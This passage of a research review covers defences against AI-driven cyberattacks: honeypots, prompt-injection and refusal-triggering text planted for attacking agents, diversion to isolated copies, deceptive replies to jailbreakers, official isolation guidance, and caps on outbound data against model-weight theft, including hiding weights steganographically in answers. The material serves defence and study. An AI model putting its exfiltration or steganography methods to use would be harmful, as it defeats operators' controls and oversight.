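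In Honeyval, Vero and colleagues tested agents on the real applications, with and without a warning that they might face a honeypot. The warning had no consistent effect, as two agents broke into more applications when warned and two into slightly fewer. One possible reason is that each agent had only one target, so an agent that suspected a trap could not switch to another machine and could only continue or give up.

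Rouxii's agents did have alternatives, and a warning changed their plans. At the end of each run, the researchers asked the model for its next move, then asked again after telling it that honeypots were present. The model chose to avoid 23% of the targets it had intended to attack when asked without the warning, and 40% when asked with it. These percentages combine real services with decoys, so they don't show how many real services the warning would have protected. They also describe what the models said they would do, and the Honeyquest results suggest this may not match what they actually do.

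The clearest case of agents avoiding real targets comes from Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026). The company planted a fake security report in its test environment that described real, vulnerable targets as canaries. Four of the models it tested reached at least one of their objectives in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, leaving exploitable targets untouched.

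Tracebit has an obvious interest in this result and says that more capable models are harder to deceive. The trick also depends on the attacker being unable to check the claim. Cordeiro and colleagues' informed agents made only one mistake in 142 judgements of a real login service, but no one had given them a false report about it. Tracebit's agents had a false report and no special training in recognising decoys. Neither experiment shows whether an agent that can test a machine for itself would still believe a false report about it.

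## Experiments on traps that stop or divert attackers

*Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports on Tracebit's test of canaries against ten AI models. The strongest models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the canaries gave defenders a head start of about eight minutes. A trap that also slows, diverts or stops the attacker could give defenders more time.

### Holding a worm's connections open

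In 2001 Code Red, a worm that copied itself from machine to machine, was scanning the internet for vulnerable web servers. In *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea*, Liston recalls that it scanned his network constantly and that most ways of stopping it were illegal. He decided to slow it down instead, with a tarpit called LaBrea.

LaBrea takes over a network's unused addresses. When a router has traffic for an address, it broadcasts a request on the local network to find the machine that has it. If no machine replies for a few seconds, LaBrea replies as if it were a machine at that address, and the router sends LaBrea the traffic. Liston used only 20–30% of his addresses, and he could treat anything sent to the others as hostile.

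Two computers normally open a connection with a three-step handshake, in which the caller requests a connection, the other computer accepts and the caller confirms. LaBrea accepts and then ignores everything that follows. The worm's machine treats the connection as good, so it keeps trying to send data until its own time limit runs out. The trap needs little computing power or bandwidth because LaBrea sends only one short reply and can tell the caller to send data in small pieces. Leonard (2001), in *Right way to gum up CodeRed (I think)*, told other network operators that LaBrea ran from a floppy disk on an old computer and held each connection attempt for up to 24 minutes.

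Another early user tried Liston's idea with a different program before LaBrea existed. One computer covered a whole block of addresses. Every minute, about six infected machines contacted it, and it used up roughly 15 minutes of the worm's time. According to a news report carried by HITB, some machines that connected to LaBrea had been stuck for over a week. These are enthusiasts' observations on their own networks, so they don't show how much the tarpit slowed the worm elsewhere. A worm's author can defeat a tarpit by setting a shorter time limit or opening many connections at once.

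### Misleading an AI agent with planted text

A silent connection delays an AI agent but gives its model nothing to read, whereas newer traps give the model text. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes an early one called Mantis, which sets up decoys and uses prompt injection against attacking agents. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques, most of which need no prompt injection. They plant false or confusing information where an agent will look during an attack, such as in logs, file names and web pages.

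The researchers' cloaks hide real targets or draw the agent away from them. A false log entry can convince an agent that the operator has already fixed every known flaw, and special characters can hide a version number from a model while leaving it visible to people. In one test, they nested 250 folders with inviting names inside one another. Over 20 trials, the agent consistently followed the folders to the bottom.

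Honey reveals that an intruder is present and whether it is a language model. The researchers made passwords containing characters that people and models read differently, so a copied password shows whether a person or a model copied it. Some of the characters worked on all four models they tried.

Traps exhaust, confuse or stop the agent. The researchers lured one agent into listing more than 2,000 files, and each later step took 60 times as long because the list stayed in its memory. Other traps sent agents into loops or got them to run code the defender had supplied. Agents using GPT-4o fell for the code traps 75% of the time, while those using Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided them 44% of the time. However, running code on the computer an intruder is using is a counter-attack, and that computer may belong to someone else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, worked partly from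 an outside server they had taken over.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested 4,233 planted items on three attack programs, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, with four models from 2024. The techniques succeeded in 55% to 68% of cases on average, depending on the model. But for false information, success generally meant that the agent had copied the claim into its notes, a much weaker result than stopping the attack.

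They also tested complete attacks, in which PentestGPT with GPT-4o tried to break into 11 practice machines. Without the defence, it succeeded in 19 of 33 runs. After the researchers planted ten items on each machine, it failed in all of another 33 runs. The published success rate of 100% slightly overstates the defence's effect, because the agent had failed on three of the machines even without it. The researchers also assumed that no human would step in when the agent got stuck, but a determined attacker might well do so.

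Warning the agent about the techniques cut their success rate from 84% to 1%, but the warned agent also rejected 94% of harmless items, which made it nearly useless for attacking.

### Triggering the attacker's own safety refusals

Commercial models refuse to discuss some subjects, and a defender can use this to interrupt an attack. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues included triggering refusals among their 15 techniques. Tracebit's working paper *Context Bombs* (July 2026) reports a larger test on newer models. A context bomb is a short text, hidden in a decoy, about a subject that the attacker's model or its provider won't handle.

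The researchers built an AWS account that resembled a company's, with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. They gave each agent a key with few permissions and told it to explore the account and have as much impact as it could without destroying anything. In the trapped version, one decoy secret contained the text, and reading the secret also alerted the defender.

Across 152 runs with five models, the share of runs that completed at least one attack path fell from 91% without the trap to 15% with it. The share that gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained that access in 93% of runs without the trap and in none with it. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the least affected, but it still went from completing at least one path in 80% of runs to 22%. Every run that completed a path despite the trap also set off the alert.

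The text has to suit the model. References to dangerous biology stopped the two Western models, and references to subjects that are politically sensitive in China often stopped Chinese models that ran on Chinese providers' servers. If those providers' filters caused the stops, an attacker could avoid the filters by downloading the same model and running it elsewhere.

Tracebit, which sells decoys, added context bombs to its product the same week it published the research. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* notes that the researchers did not test models whose safeguards had been removed. An attacker who expects this trap has good reason to choose such a model. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the text from any effect of the decoy that held it, because the untrapped account contained no decoys. The fall for Opus 4.8 is too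 large for a decoy effect to matter much, but such an effect could account for some of the smaller differences.

The planted text can also stop the operator's own AI tools. Tracebit suggests choosing a subject for the text that the operator's models tolerate, and argues that an assistant fixing one problem is less likely than an intruder to open every secret in the account. That argument is weaker after a break-in, when responders may ask an assistant to check every secret. The text could then block the responders, as safety filters blocked Hugging Face's staff.

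### Making an attack slower and more expensive

Tracebit's October 2026 study used the term "context bomb" for a wider range of traps, including false documents, slow services and apparent routes to valuable data. It tested nine of them against seven models and excluded runs that ended in a refusal, so the results mainly measure deception. The account without these traps contained ordinary canaries, unlike the one in July, which makes it a better comparison.

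One of the nine traps works much like a tarpit. It offers the agent encrypted material in stages, drawing the agent into real code-breaking work. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, took 31.2 minutes on average to reach its first objective with this trap, compared with 4.0 minutes without it. The trap delayed the model by about 27 minutes but did not stop it in any of the ten runs.

With all nine traps in place, 13 of 70 runs reached at least one objective within the two-hour limit, compared with 70 of 71 without them. After five minutes, 41 of the runs without traps had succeeded, but none of the runs with traps had. For an operator with someone on call, that early delay may matter more than the result at two hours.

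GPT-6 Astra accounted for eight of the 13 successes, reaching an objective in eight of its ten trapped runs. But with traps, its average run took 81 minutes instead of nine, cost $21.77 in model fees instead of $5.55, and completed 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4.

Across the six models with complete cost records, spending per completed objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10. As in Xie and colleagues' test, the cost matters less to an attacker with a large budget. Tracebit acknowledges that such attackers can also run several attempts in parallel.

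### Moving the attacker to a copy

In all these tests the real targets stayed within the attacker's reach, so the defence depended on the agent choosing badly or giving up. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a trap that puts the real target out of reach. Once a router identifies a visitor as an attacker, it sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The copy has its own storage and a fake secret, so the attacker can break into it without harming the original.

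Before any attack, one AI agent reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. Another designs decoy pages and fake service addresses, hints that lead to them, and fake credentials. Automatic checks reject any plan that would change how the real application behaves. During an attack, the router follows fixed rules without calling a model.

The router first treats every visitor as normal. A visitor becomes a suspect after sending something that resembles a known attack, or if five out of twenty requests are for pages that don't exist. The router confirms the visitor as an attacker if they access a decoy page or fake service, use a fake credential, or send an attack to one of the predicted places. From that request onward, the visitor gets the copy. The router delays deceptive replies by two to four seconds and never moves anyone back.

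Roh and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no defence, and the second had the prepared decoys and the router. The third added stricter rules for confirming suspects, a guard that stops the real secret from leaving, and a model that plants new decoys on the copy during the attack.

The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, which ran on a DeepSeek model. ARTEX is the attack program that a thief had used to check stolen keys in the Dragos study. Opus attacked 40 applications with known critical vulnerabilities. ARTEX attacked the same 40 and then 20 more that the researchers had not used when designing the defence. The attackers were not told which vulnerability an application had or whether it contained decoys, but they were instructed to distrust convenient shortcuts.

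| Attacker and targets | Real targets compromised with no defence | With prepared decoys and router | With the additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 applications | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, same 40 applications | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new applications | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The results on the 20 new applications are the most persuasive, because the researchers designed the defence after observing Opus attack the original 40. ARTEX's result of zero compromises on those 40 comes from only 31 valid runs, after the researchers excluded several in which it had used a forbidden web tool. Each attacker tried each application only once per condition, so chance could have changed individual results. Across both sets of applications, ARTEX achieved no compromises in 51 valid runs against the prepared decoys, which is consistent with a true compromise rate of up to 7%.

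ARTEX was still as capable an attacker as before. With the prepared decoys, it broke into the copies of 14 of the original 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router usually identified it within about half a minute, after a median of five or six requests. In two of the 51 runs, though, requests carrying attack code reached the real application before the router identified ARTEX, and the defender was lucky that none of them worked.

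The AI agent that read the code was less good at predicting where the attacks would come, naming the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. When it was wrong, the router still caught ARTEX because ARTEX explored widely and touched something else, in one case after more than 31,000 requests to a page that didn't exist. A quieter attacker who went straight to an unpredicted flaw might never encounter a decoy.

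The decoys also misled ARTEX, which reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys. In 20 of those 30 runs, it had not broken into anything. Opus 4.8 never reported one. An attacker who received a fake secret might be satisfied and leave, or might discover the trap as soon as they tried to use it.

Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that blocks confirmed attackers. Blocking might have protected the real applications just as well, since the router would identify the same visitors at the same moment. The argument for diverting attackers to a copy is that they may carry on there, whereas a blocked attacker knows to come back from another address. This advantage is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because each attacker had its own entrance to the application and couldn't change identity. On the open internet, an attacker could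 change identity, and the router would treat them as a new visitor.

### Legitimate users on the copy

Preparing the decoys cost about $2 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes. The operator also has to run a second copy of everything. The larger burden may fall on users whom the router mistakes for attackers.

A user who is blocked sees an error message and can ask for help, but a user sent to the copy by mistake may see a page that looks right and have no reason to complain. If they change a delivery address or file a fault report, the copy accepts the entry and the real system never receives it. An engineer might lower a temperature limit, see the new value on the screen and leave, while the real machine keeps the old one. Because the router never moves a visitor back, the mistake lasts until someone notices it. Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way of returning such users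 to the real system.

To check for such mistakes, the researchers ran an automatic visitor that followed links through each application. In 117 runs, the router never confirmed the visitor as an attacker. It marked the visitor as a suspect twice, both times on one application whose broken links led to missing pages. But the visitor didn't log in, search, upload files or send requests from other software, each of which gives the router more chances to make a mistake.

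Even a low error rate can put more honest users than attackers on the copy, because a service has far more honest users. Suppose that 10,000 honest users and five attackers visit, and the router sends every attacker to the copy but also sends one honest user in a thousand. The copy then holds ten honest users and five attackers.

Shared connections could make this much worse. A working router would have to recognise visitors by their login session or their internet address. If it used addresses, one infected laptop could cause everyone in the same office to be sent to the copy. An inference provider would have the same problem with resellers, because requests from thousands of customers may reach it through one gateway. Using sessions would avoid this, but an attacker could then escape the copy by starting a new session.

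### Misleading replies to people who manipulate a model

A copy of an application protects it from break-ins, but attackers can jailbreak a model without breaking in. Models usually refuse suspicious requests, so attackers know to rephrase them. In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that instead gives evasive or misleading replies to make attackers think they are making progress.

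The system has four AI agents. One stalls attackers with vague answers, and another gives replies that look helpful but contain nothing usable. A third records the attacker's methods, and the fourth uses those records to decide how strongly the system should respond. The system is supposed to answer honest questions directly.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 100 manipulative conversations of three to ten turns, which began innocently and gradually became more harmful. Depending on the model, 6% to 14% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 11% to 26% for the best of four rival defences. The system misled attackers in 53% to 67% of cases, about twice as often as the best rival. Other language models judged which replies were harmful or misleading, so the test doesn't show that a person would have believed the misleading replies. The protected models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro,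 were old, and newer ones may need less protection.

Li and colleagues then tried 100 harmless conversations on subjects such as writing, mathematics and programming. The models' average helpfulness scores ranged from 7.1 to 8.4, and they conclude that the system doesn't harm ordinary users. But questions on these subjects are unlikely to be mistaken for attacks. The users at risk of that mistake are those with a good reason to ask about something dangerous, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a security analyst asking how an intruder's program works.

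One of the researchers' examples shows how such a person could get caught. A user discusses accountability in government, then drug abuse among politicians, then past leaders whose impairments affected their decisions. The system's estimated probability that the user is malicious rises from 9% to 34% to 55%. In the example, the user plans to request a defamatory article, but a history student could raise the same three topics.

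A refusal would annoy the student, who could look elsewhere. A misleading answer is worse because the student may believe it. Someone responding to a break-in might spend an hour following useless advice, or leave a compromised machine running because the reply made it seem clean. Hugging Face's responders knew that the hosted models had refused, so they switched to another one. If the replies had been deceptive, the responders might have kept using those models.

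An operator could reduce this risk by refusing openly in doubtful cases and deceiving only visitors it has much stronger reasons to suspect. It could also give approved security staff an account that the system never deceives, though this would not protect strangers with honest questions.

### Alert, delay, diversion and halt

The figures below come from different tests, so they don't rank the traps. The experiments didn't test most of the weaknesses in the last column.

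| Trap | Main effect | Result | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBrea | Delay | Up to 24 minutes per connection attempt | A short time limit or many connections at once |
| Planted text (Ayzenshteyn and colleagues) | Halt | Runs that found a way in fell from 19 of 33 to none | A human who takes over from the agent |
| Refusal text (Tracebit, July) | Alert and halt | Successful runs fell from 91% to 15% | A model without safeguards |
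| Nine combined traps (Tracebit, October) | Delay and diversion | Successful runs fell from 99% to 19% | A stronger model, or several attempts in parallel |
| Copy of the application (Roh and colleagues) | Diversion | ARTEX's compromises fell from 35 of 60 to none | A success before identification, or a change of identity |
| Misleading replies (Li and colleagues) | Delay and diversion | 6% to 14% of jailbreaks succeeded | Checking the replies with another model |

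Halting an attack is the most attractive of these effects, but it may be the least durable. An attacker whose agent stops at a planted text can restart it with another model, or use ordinary software to remove suspicious text before the model reads it. Tracebit's July test did not measure second attempts. The alert is harder to undo, because the operator has already received it. Halting an agent for ten minutes may therefore be enough, provided someone uses the time to cancel the stolen key.

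Diversion can last longer because the attacker doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. It is also the most demanding method for the operator, who has to keep the copy isolated and convincing. In seven of Roh and colleagues' runs, ARTEX encountered machine names that distinguished the copy from the original, though there is no sign that it recognized what they meant.

The danger to honest users depends mainly on where the trap is. LaBrea answers at addresses that nobody uses, and Tracebit's text sits in a secret that no one needs, so few people will meet either by accident. The copy and the misleading replies work on services that customers use, so they have to tell customers from attackers. That gets harder in a crisis, because honest people start to behave like attackers. Engineers try old addresses that no longer work, log in from unfamiliar places and ask urgent questions about malicious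 code. Neither Roh and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested their systems on people behaving like that.

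## Official guidance on isolating vital systems and limiting outbound data

Disconnecting a system cuts off everyone on the other side of the connection, so the operator doesn't have to tell attackers from honest users. The main advice on how to disconnect systems comes from government security agencies and is expert judgement. The agencies explain their reasoning but report no trials of the plan they recommend. They wrote the plan for critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies, so applying it to AI services is an inference.

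### Planning for a crisis without suppliers

On May 5, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify, an initiative modelled on advice the Australian government had published the year before. Cybersecurity Dive reports that intelligence agencies had warned that China might sabotage Western infrastructure to keep the United States and its allies from interfering in an invasion of Taiwan.

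CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation for weeks or months because it expects suppliers to be unreliable in a conflict. It also expects intruders to be inside operational technology (OT) already. Cutting the connection stops an intruder from sending new commands, but a program planted earlier may keep running, so operators also have to be able to recover if isolation fails.

To prepare for recovery, operators document their systems, back up important files and practise replacing equipment or running it by hand. According to *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, they should also look for recovery procedures that depend on licensing servers or the business network. For example, a backup system that must contact its vendor to start won't start if the vendor is unreachable.

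CI Fortify is not binding. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to influence later inspections, insurance disputes and lawsuits, though the firm sells advice on such matters and so has a reason to stress this. By May, CISA had begun the first few assessments of how well operators can work in isolation, which could eventually show whether the advice is practical.

On July 28, CISA, the FBI, the Australian Signals Directorate and other partner agencies published a more detailed joint guide. In its announcement, CISA (2026) calls physical isolation the most risk-effective solution and describes the alternatives as temporary measures for organisations that can't achieve it.

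### Six steps before anyone disconnects anything

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guide, *CI Fortify*, sets out six steps. Operators first identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service. They then identify the customers who most need it and set a target for supplying them, such as a number of megawatts. For an AI operator, the smallest set would include the model server, the storage that holds the weights, the program that checks customers' keys, and the cooling. The target might be a number of answers per minute for a hospital.

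In the third step, operators group systems that are similarly critical and similarly exposed to attack, so they can put each group in its own network zone. In the fourth, they record every connection to the vital systems, including emergency access for vendors and links to private clouds. For each connection, they note its owner, the information it carries, how soon they would need to restore it and how much recent data they could tolerate losing. Some connections serve other companies, so operators have to work out the consequences with those companies too.

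The fifth step costs the most, because operators have to build the points at which they will disconnect and remove anything that would stop the vital systems from working alone. They write and test an isolation plan only after this work is done. An operator who wrote the plan first would know which cables to unplug but not what would stop working. The agencies recommend keeping a paper copy, since staff may not be able to open a plan stored on the office network when they need it.

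### From remote logins to complete isolation

The agencies illustrate a gradual plan with a fictional electricity transmission company that disconnects in five stages as the threat grows. The third and fourth columns of the table illustrate how an AI operator might adapt the plan if it owns its machines and serves both the public and a few critical customers. These two columns do not come from the agencies.

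| Stage | Electricity company | AI service (illustration) | What the AI operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | End remote workers' access to OT | End logins from home and by outside contractors | Repairs by anyone off site |
| 2 | End remote access to OT from the company's own premises | End logins to the model servers from office computers | Routine management from staff desks |
| 3 | Cut all connections between OT and other systems | Cut links to email, billing, code storage and outside log services | New software, billing and outside monitoring |
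| 4 | Cut lower-priority connections to other OT networks | Cut links to other data centres and to less critical customers | Spare capacity and most customers |
| 5 | Isolate OT and vital systems completely | Serve only users on the same isolated network | Every customer outside that network |

The first two stages have relatively minor drawbacks and block an outsider who has stolen an engineer's password. They require preparation, because an operator whose engineers all work from home would otherwise lock out the people who can repair the service. An operator that rents its model can stop its own staff from logging in, but it can't disconnect the inference provider's staff.

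The comparison with electricity no longer holds at stage 5, because an AI operator delivers its product over the network it would cut. Complete isolation therefore suits a model whose users are on the same site, such as one that helps engineers in a control room, but it would take a public chatbot offline.

Complete isolation remains the agencies' goal for vital systems, but they accept it may not be feasible for organisations that depend on internet-facing services. In a web version of the guide, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises such organisations to strengthen the boundary around their vital systems, fully separate the systems that manage them, and restrict traffic with network rules. They should also be able to rebuild compromised systems quickly. This advice probably applies to more commercial AI services than the five stages do.

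An organisation that must keep exchanging data can also consider a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway between networks with different levels of trust. For an AI service, such a gateway could accept short text questions from a hospital and reject files. It would still let a prompt injection through, since that is also text.

The agencies tell operators to decide in advance what will trigger each stage, but don't suggest any thresholds. An AI operator might start stage 1 when a national agency raises its threat level and stage 3 when an intruder has administrator rights. Without triggers set in advance, exhausted staff would have to decide in the middle of an attack whether an outage would be more harmful than staying connected.

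### Shared equipment and hidden dependencies

Many organisations separate their networks with VLANs and similar rules in shared equipment instead of physically. The agencies accept such rules only as a stopgap and are similarly cautious about systems that configure a whole network from one central program. An attacker who controls that program may be able to remove the separation everywhere at once.

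This is a particular problem for an AI operator that rents machines from a cloud provider. The operator's private network is usually a set of rules in equipment shared with other customers. The operator has no cable to unplug. It can disconnect its network by changing the rules, but it relies on the provider's control system to do so.

When an operator has to use a telecoms company's lines between sites, the agencies advise it to treat them as hostile and encrypt everything it sends. They recommend a dedicated device for this because they don't trust the encryption built into OT equipment. Encryption stops an attacker from reading the traffic or altering it unnoticed, but the line can still fail, so the operator also needs a plan for losing it.

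A system on its own equipment can still depend on services elsewhere. The agencies list several that OT often shares with office networks:

- login services, and the services that give machines their names and addresses
- certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to one another
- time signals that keep clocks in step
- storage, backups and the documents that record how equipment is configured

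Some of these dependencies cause trouble long after the disconnection. A model server that has already loaded its weights can keep answering after staff cut the link to shared storage, but if it restarts a week later, it can't reload them, and staff may not connect the failure with the disconnection. Clocks drift until login systems start rejecting requests, and a certificate can expire while the service that renews it is out of reach. A one-hour test would miss these faults, and CISA expects isolation to last for weeks or months.

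The agencies also recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together. If staff isolate only the model server during a test, it may still get its clock signal from another vital system, which gets it from the internet. The test would succeed, but both systems would lose the signal when staff isolate everything in a real crisis.

An isolated system can still depend on power and cooling controlled from another network. The Australian Signals Directorate advises managing backup power, cooling and physical security from the most critical networks. If the office network controlled the cooling instead, an intruder there could switch it off and stop an isolated model server without connecting to it.

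### Commanding a system after isolating it

Operators of an isolated system still need a way to command it. The agencies recommend a separate management network for this. It should have its own connections to firewalls and routers, and staff should use it only from privileged access workstations, which are computers reserved for administration. These are safer than ordinary laptops because nobody uses them for email or web browsing.

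If equipment has no dedicated management connection, the agencies suggest reserving one of its ordinary data connections for management traffic only. An operator whose sites are far apart may have to run the management network over a telecoms company's lines, with its own encryption. Nobody should be able to enter the management network from a less trusted one.

Protecting the management path matters most when a system is isolated by firewall rules, because anyone who can reach the firewall's settings can reverse the isolation. An AI operator that closes the customer port with a firewall rule has to assume that an intruder on the management network can open it again.

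This advice is hard to combine with the early stages of the plan. An operator that ends all remote logins also locks out off-site engineers who need to pause a misbehaving model or restore clean weights. It could station someone at each data centre or keep one dedicated encrypted line open for a few administrators, but on-site staffing is expensive and an open line gives an intruder a target. Neither option would let an on-call engineer work from home on an ordinary laptop.

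### Checking that the isolation holds

Isolation can fail without anyone noticing. A technician may connect a laptop to two networks at once, or a forgotten link may start carrying traffic after the main one goes down. The agencies advise operators to keep checking routing tables, which list where network equipment should send traffic. A new entry that leads from the isolated network to the office network means something has connected the two.

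Operators should also test the isolation directly, using a monitoring program that regularly tries to connect the isolated network and the office network in both directions and alerts staff if it succeeds. An AI operator could run the same test from inside the container where its model executes code. This would help catch outgoing connections that still work after the operator closes both the customer port and the management port.

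Isolated systems miss security updates, and the agencies warn that these systems also become harder to monitor from outside. An AI operator that sends its logs to an outside security company would lose that company's help unless it had installed a data diode. Without one, it would need its own staff trained to read the logs. The machines that check staff's USB sticks for malicious code may also miss updates, which would make the checks less reliable the longer the isolation lasts.

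These risks are greatest when the operator reconnects, because its systems are then exposed to the internet with weeks of missing updates. The agencies tell operators to account for this, but they set out stages only for disconnecting, not for reconnecting. A prudent operator would first install updates and search for intruders, then reconnect its most important customers before restoring remote logins.

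### Security levels for model weights

An AI operator that has to stay connected can still restrict the data that leaves its network. This matters most for the servers that hold model weights, and much of the thinking about it goes back to RAND's 2024 report on securing those weights. The report defines five security levels by the attackers an operator could withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

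In FAR.AI's recorded talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a speaker says that a system at level 1 of the scale can at best stop amateurs, level 3 is for defending against criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for an operator that a state has made a priority target. An operator could therefore have enough protection for ordinary times but too little for a crisis, when a state may decide that the operator's model is worth a much greater effort.

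The 2024 report is now mainly a starting point for more specific work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the report's top security level into requirements for AI data centres, assuming attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The standard is also meant to be easy to update and to keep staff productive, since staff will try to get around a rule that makes research too slow.

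RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the know-how behind models, adapts the five levels and identifies 44 ways to steal it. Each level adds to the measures in the levels below it. RAND thinks most leading developers may already take many of the lower-level measures. Restricting outbound data does less to protect algorithmic insights, because a useful one may fit in one sentence.

### Capping the data that leaves

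Outbound limits work better for weights because weights are so large. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping the data that leaves the servers running a model. In the best case, an intruder who completely controlled those servers still couldn't get the weights out. Even a looser cap would force the intruder to use a substantial share of the outgoing traffic, which is harder to hide.

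Anthropic published an account of its own outbound bandwidth controls in 2025. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) cites it, along with RAND and Greenblatt, in discussing why such limits are promising. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that over the network, whatever method they used. The cap works without recognising the thief, unlike a trap or a filter.

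That guarantee applies to a cap on the total amount of data. A cap on speed only delays the thief, and simple arithmetic gives the delay. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second (1 Gbit/s), copying it takes:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.2\ \text{hours}$$

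At 10 million bits a second, the same copy takes 9.3 days. A low cap is worth having because staff are much more likely to notice a theft that takes nine days than one that takes two hours. But the operator can't set the cap below what customers need. A busy text service might send a million tokens a second, which at 4 bytes each is 32 million bits a second. A connection with just enough capacity for this service could carry the whole model out in 2.9 days.

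A thief who used the entire 32 Mbit/s would leave no bandwidth for customers, whose complaints would reveal the theft, so a careful thief would take only a small share. The table shows copying times for the full model and for a compressed version about one-seventh the size.

| Speed available to the thief | Full model, 1 terabyte | Compressed model, 144 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
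| 32 Mbit/s, the service's whole capacity | 2.9 days | 10 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 32 hours |
| 0.32 Mbit/s, 1% of the service's capacity | 289 days | 42 days |

The cap on outbound data also has to be enforced on equipment that an intruder in the model server can't reconfigure, so it depends on a protected management path. Operators need to move weights when they open a new data centre or make a backup, and any exemption for these transfers gives a thief a way around the cap. An operator could prevent this by granting the exemption for a single transfer, with two people's approval, and revoking it afterwards.

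### Compression, slow theft and a drive in a pocket

The compressed size in the table comes from an experiment in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compressed the weights much more than usual, because a thief doesn't need the compressed model to run quickly and can repair the damage later with further training. They divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest entry in a shared list of patterns, and then compressed the remaining errors in the same way.

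They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining on a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the original training text, it lost only 1.6% in accuracy on a standard knowledge test. A model with random weights trained on the same text did no better than chance, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, measured from weights stored at about two bytes each. Compared with the one byte per parameter assumed in the table, the reduction is about sevenfold. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress. A 70-billion-parameter model kept most of its numerical detail at 0.1 bits per parameter, but they didn't show that it still answered questions well, so this is an extrapolation. If it held for a trillion-parameter model, the stolen file would be 12.5 gigabytes and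 would take less than an hour to send over the 32 Mbit/s connection.

Compression also helps a thief who works slowly. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who already controls the model server, opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. Hiding data in other data is called steganography. They estimate the number of days the theft takes as:

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

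$M$ is the model's size in bits and $c$ is the fraction of that size left after compression. $E$ is the number of bits the service sends each account per day, $N$ is the number of accounts the thief uses, and $s$ is the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data. If the operator has a fixed chance $p$ each day of noticing the theft, the thief succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$.

Suppose the thief's accounts receive a tenth of the service's text and a tenth of that text can carry hidden data. The thief then has 1% of the capacity, as in the table's last row. If the operator has a 1% chance of noticing each day, the thief has about a 5% chance of getting out the full model, which takes 289 days, but a 66% chance of getting out the compressed one, which takes 42. The daily chance of detection is invented for this example, and in practice it would vary. Still, a cap that looks sufficient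 for the full file may offer little protection once the thief compresses it.

A cap on total outbound data would stop slow theft, but it is hard to set low enough. The text service in this example sends about 126 terabytes a year. An uncompressed copy of the full model is about 1 terabyte, less than 1% of that output, and a compressed copy is about 0.1%. A service that sends images, speech or video has much more traffic, which makes a stolen copy easier to hide.

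Defenders can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text usually compresses better than weights, so an operator can compress its answers before they leave and lower the cap. If the answers shrank to a quarter of their size, all the times in the table that depend on the service's capacity would quadruple. The paper also proposes keeping the most capable model behind a much stricter limit. A less capable model outside that limit writes the answers and asks the capable model a few questions, and each reply contains very little data. The customer might get a worse answer than the capable model would have written.

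*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes another approach, in which a separate server checks the service's answers for signs of steganography (hidden data). The most demanding version requires the operator to run a second copy of the model alongside the first. The method detects theft but doesn't prevent it, and the researchers present it as one part of a larger defence. Brown and colleagues favour marking the weights so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy. Marking is cheap and may help in court, but it doesn't recover the stolen model.

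Limits on outbound data don't stop someone who carries the weights out of the building, and Brown and colleagues explicitly leave such insiders out of their analysis. A one-terabyte model fits on a thumb-sized drive, and copying it takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, a speed good portable drives can reach. Preventing this requires locked machines, disabled USB ports, searches at the door and rules against working alone. Isolation can make the problem worse, because it gives staff a legitimate reason to carry drives in and out.

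### A legal duty to shut a model down

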